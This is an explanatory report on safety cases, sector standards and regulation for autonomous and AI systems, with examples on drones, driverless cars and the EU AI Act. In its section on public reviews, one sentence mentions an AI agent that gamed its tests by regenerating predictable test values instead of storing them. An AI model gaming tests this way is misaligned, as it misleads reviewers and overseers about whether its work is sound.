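Detectors will miss some unfamiliar situations and agents will sometimes guess, so someone has to decide how much of this risk is acceptable before a system goes into use. That decision depends on proofs, test results and monitoring records, which measure different things. Engineers usually combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

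### A safety case for a mine drone

A safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project that prepared a safety case for a drone that inspects underground mines. The drone has no satellite positioning, and if it loses its radio link, it must retrace its path and land. It could hit a wall, a person or equipment and, at worst, start a fire or an explosion.

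Suppose the main claim is that the drone is acceptably safe to inspect one particular mine. The argument might include these smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays 50 cm from every wall if it knows its position to within 20 cm | Proof about the flight controller | Air currents are stronger than the proof assumes |
| The drone lands at once if its position error exceeds 20 cm | Runtime monitor, tested with deliberate faults | The monitor relies on the same camera as the navigation |
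| After losing its radio link, the drone returns safely at least 99% of the time | 300 test flights without a failure | All the tests took place in clean air |

A defeater is a reason the evidence might not support the claim. The proof covers every position in the tunnel but assumes that the position error stays within a limit, which the monitor checks during flight. The test flights show whether the complete drone, with its real radio and battery, gets home.

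Suppose the link fails on one flight in 100, and at most 1% of the resulting returns fail. The drone then crashes on at most about one flight in 10,000. But suppose half of all link failures happen in thick dust, which also blinds the camera. Tests in clean air provide no evidence about those cases. If every return through dust failed, the drone would crash on about one flight in 200, fifty times the earlier limit. The developers could test the drone in dust, or make it turn back as soon as visibility falls, though that new rule would need its own evidence.

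Physical tests can reveal defeaters that simulations miss. In another project from the same workshop, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that captures debris in space. Their monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose, but tests on real hardware exposed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

The conclusion also applies only to the stated mine. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) stresses that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context. It calls for developers to state what the argument does not guarantee and to revise it as conditions change.

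### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and may stop when the argument seems complete. Leveson would rather they look for ways the system could cause harm.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated much of the work as paperwork.

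Supporters of safety cases reply that this one was bad, and that a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. That is true, but it helps only if a critic has the time, information and motive to attack it. A company can assign a separate team to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and publish those it cannot answer. Reviewers of AI systems also have few established examples to compare a new case with. Kroll and Berzins described assurance cases for AI in 2022 as ad hoc.

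### What sector standards require for unforeseen conditions

Standards for cars and aircraft give developers and reviewers a common starting point. They have to cover more than malfunctions, because a car can fail to recognise a lane closed only by cones even when its camera and software work as designed.

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers this type of hazard. Under the standard, developers classify situations as known or unknown and as hazardous or not. They reduce known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and they search for unknown ones with varied road tests and simulations. The closure marked only by cones starts as an unknown hazard. Once a test or an incident reveals it, developers must address it or justify the remaining risk.

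UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. Developers choose measurable warning signs and track them after release. Suppose a safety case claims that cars enter closed lanes less than once in a million miles. If the fleet does so more often, the claim is false and the developers must revise the case, even if nobody was hurt.

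ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar ideas to the AI components of road vehicles. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the learned component, argue that its data represent the conditions of use, and keep checking its performance on the road. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must convert to another type or withdraw within six years.

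The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance". Developers trace each piece of code in ordinary aircraft software to a requirement, but they cannot do this for the numbers inside a neural network. Instead, they show that the training data cover the conditions the system is designed for (its operational design domain), that they controlled the training process, and that the trained model performs well on new data from that domain. The system must also monitor whether it is still inside the domain. The second issue of EASA's guidance, published in March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not fully autonomous aircraft. In November 2025, the agency proposed a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

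These documents require developers to search for hazards that nobody has listed, but they give no general rule for when the search is sufficient, so someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Following them is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of these activities compulsory. It applies to providers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever the providers are based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its main duties concern high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout a system's life, and to test the system against measures and thresholds they set beforehand. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy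 and robustness, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve it.

The Act does not set the thresholds. The duty of oversight may also protect less than it seems to. Kroll and Berzins point out that human supervisors are often ineffective because they tire of alarms, lose skills they no longer practise, or misunderstand what the system is doing.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts.

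Most systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company can keep selling new units of an old model as long as its design stays the same. This spares companies from reassessing products that may have worked well for years, but it could discourage them from making a safety improvement large enough to end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

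Driverless cars and aircraft fall largely outside these duties because the Act leaves them to the laws of their own sectors. The 2026 amendment treats machinery the same way. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The Commission must also take the Act's requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components in aircraft. A coding agent that manages a car-rental company's database would probably not count as high-risk.

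### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The United States relies mainly on voluntary commitments for advanced AI models. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December they agreed on dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

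| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls bear directly on unintended harm because one of their purposes is to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as the White House put it (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But the commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves".

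An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a separate, also voluntary, federal review of powerful models before release. A draft had given the government 90 days for the review. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the president shortened this to 30 days after industry objected.

### Self-assessment or independent review

Developers know their systems best and can inspect them without exposing trade secrets. Self-assessment is also cheaper and faster, which matters when software changes every month. Under the EU AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are currently the only ones on that list that may need an outside assessor.

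The main argument against self-assessment is that developers gain from a favourable result. A regulator that depends on a company's reports also cannot easily tell when one is incomplete. In 2023, for example, a car operated by Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise no longer holds its permits for deployment or driverless testing.

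An outside reviewer may have the same difficulty. The insurance researchers who checked Waymo's crash record, for example, needed the company's mileage data. An auditor under the White House accord will work for the company it audits and may see only what that company provides. The company can also decline to rehire an auditor whose findings it dislikes. The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. It can appoint independent auditors, demand access to a system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover to compel cooperation.

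People also disagree about how much of a review should be public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the US government has kept its framework for reviewing models private, which has frustrated smaller developers. In September, a coalition asked the president to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Without knowing what a review requires, outsiders cannot judge whether it is demanding, and small companies cannot prepare for it. However, publishing every test would let developers or the systems themselves adapt to the tests, like the agent that regenerated predictable test values instead of storing them. A reviewer could publish the criteria and results but keep the individual test cases secret until after the review.

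### Approval before use or correction after incidents

California requires approval before driverless cars enter service. Under rules adopted on April 28, 2026, manufacturers first test with a safety driver and then without one. They must complete 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, and submit "a structured safety case" (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), reviews passenger safety. In August 2026, it ruled on Waymo's updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (CPUC, 2026).

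The mileage requirement can reveal only gross problems. The human benchmark that Waymo uses is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car would average 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. Even a car ten times as dangerous would have a 15% chance of completing the distance without one. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that it was better than the benchmark. The rest of the case for a permit therefore has to come from other evidence, such as simulation, track tests and the records of similar vehicles.

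Some critics think these requirements are too weak, especially for trucks. The Teamsters (2026), a union whose members include truck drivers, sued to have the rules on heavy vehicles repealed. They argue that the state should have studied the consequences thoroughly before allowing 80,000-pound driverless trucks, and that the process lacked public input. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) lists three public comment periods between April 2025 and February 2026. That weakens the complaint about public input but does not settle whether the department studied the risks well enough.

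Others think approval takes too long. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, has called unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America", CGTN (2026) reports. A stronger objection is that delay can also cause injuries. At the mileage of early 2026, Waymo's cars would have about 11 injury crashes a month, compared with 64 for human drivers. Keeping such a fleet off the road for a year would therefore mean more than 600 additional injury crashes, if people drove the same distance instead.

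But nobody knows those figures before the fleet has driven. If the cars had turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers, releasing them would have caused an extra 64 injury crashes a month. Topcu and colleagues recognise that overly strict requirements may stifle innovation and that overly weak ones endanger the public today. Regulators can limit both problems by letting a small fleet start early and grow as its record improves. This delays some of the benefit but keeps the harm small if the system is worse than expected.

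Correcting a system after incidents can work well for harm that is frequent, visible and limited, such as minor crashes in a large fleet. Fast reporting helps. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies must give California details of an incident within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases. Correction after incidents is much less suitable for rare or irreversible harm.

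Software agents can also reach many users before anyone notices a fault. Releasing an update gradually protects users only if each stage lasts long enough to reveal the harm. Suppose an update makes an agent delete the wrong data once in 100,000 sessions, and users start a million sessions a day. If the company takes a week to find and remove the fault, the agent will make about 70 wrong deletions. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would reduce the expected number to 0.7. But there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no wrong deletions that week, and the company might wrongly conclude that the update was safe. After four weeks, the chance of having seen none falls to 6%.

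These arguments support requiring approval in advance when a first failure could be catastrophic or when nobody could correct the problem quickly. For a coding agent that works on recoverable files, the developer's own checks and rapid correction may be enough. Giving the same agent permission to delete backups would require more evidence.

### A better average or no tolerance for particular hazards

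In November 2026, California banned Waymo's cars from freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The state judged this "an imminent hazard to public safety", ABC News reports, although nobody had been hurt. The ban raises the question of whether a good overall record can excuse a known hazard.

The argument for judging self-driving cars by their average safety is that banning a car that prevents many ordinary crashes but occasionally creates an unusual danger could leave more people killed or injured overall. A regulator that reacted to every strange mistake would also hold machines to a standard that human drivers, who also enter construction zones, do not meet.

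This argument does not apply well to Waymo's freeway driving. The company's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and its record on city streets cannot show that the benefits of freeway rides outweigh the danger to road workers. The risk also falls on people who did not choose it and may gain little from the service. Overall safety can improve even as one group becomes less safe. If driverless cars prevented ten injuries among passengers and caused two among road workers, the total would fall by eight, but the workers could reasonably object if the company could have prevented theirs too.

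Waymo also knew about the hazard, and the incursions continued after it had restricted its service and changed its software. Under ISO 21448's approach, developers need a specific remedy or a specific justification for a hazard they have found, and good results elsewhere can't substitute for either.

However, Waymo could never meet a demand to prove that there will be no incursions at all. The restriction will remain until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), but that condition doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Suppose the fleet met 50 freeway closures a night. If it passed 300 without a mistake, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1%, which would still allow one incursion every two nights. To show that there would be fewer than one a year, the fleet would have to pass about 55,000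 closures without a mistake, which would take three years.

According to KQED, the order covers testing as well as normal service, so Waymo cannot collect that evidence on California's freeways in the meantime. It could reconstruct past closures on a track and vary their layout in simulation. It could also get the locations of planned closures from road authorities and keep its cars away from them. Waymo would then not depend entirely on its cars recognising cones, and the state could check that the cars avoid planned closures without waiting three years.

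The state's order was also limited, stopping the freeway rides but letting Waymo continue on surface streets, where the evidence of fewer injuries is strong. A regulator that can restrict a single type of road or task can address a known hazard without giving up the whole benefit. This is harder with a general-purpose AI model, because its developer may not be able to separate the dangerous uses from the rest.
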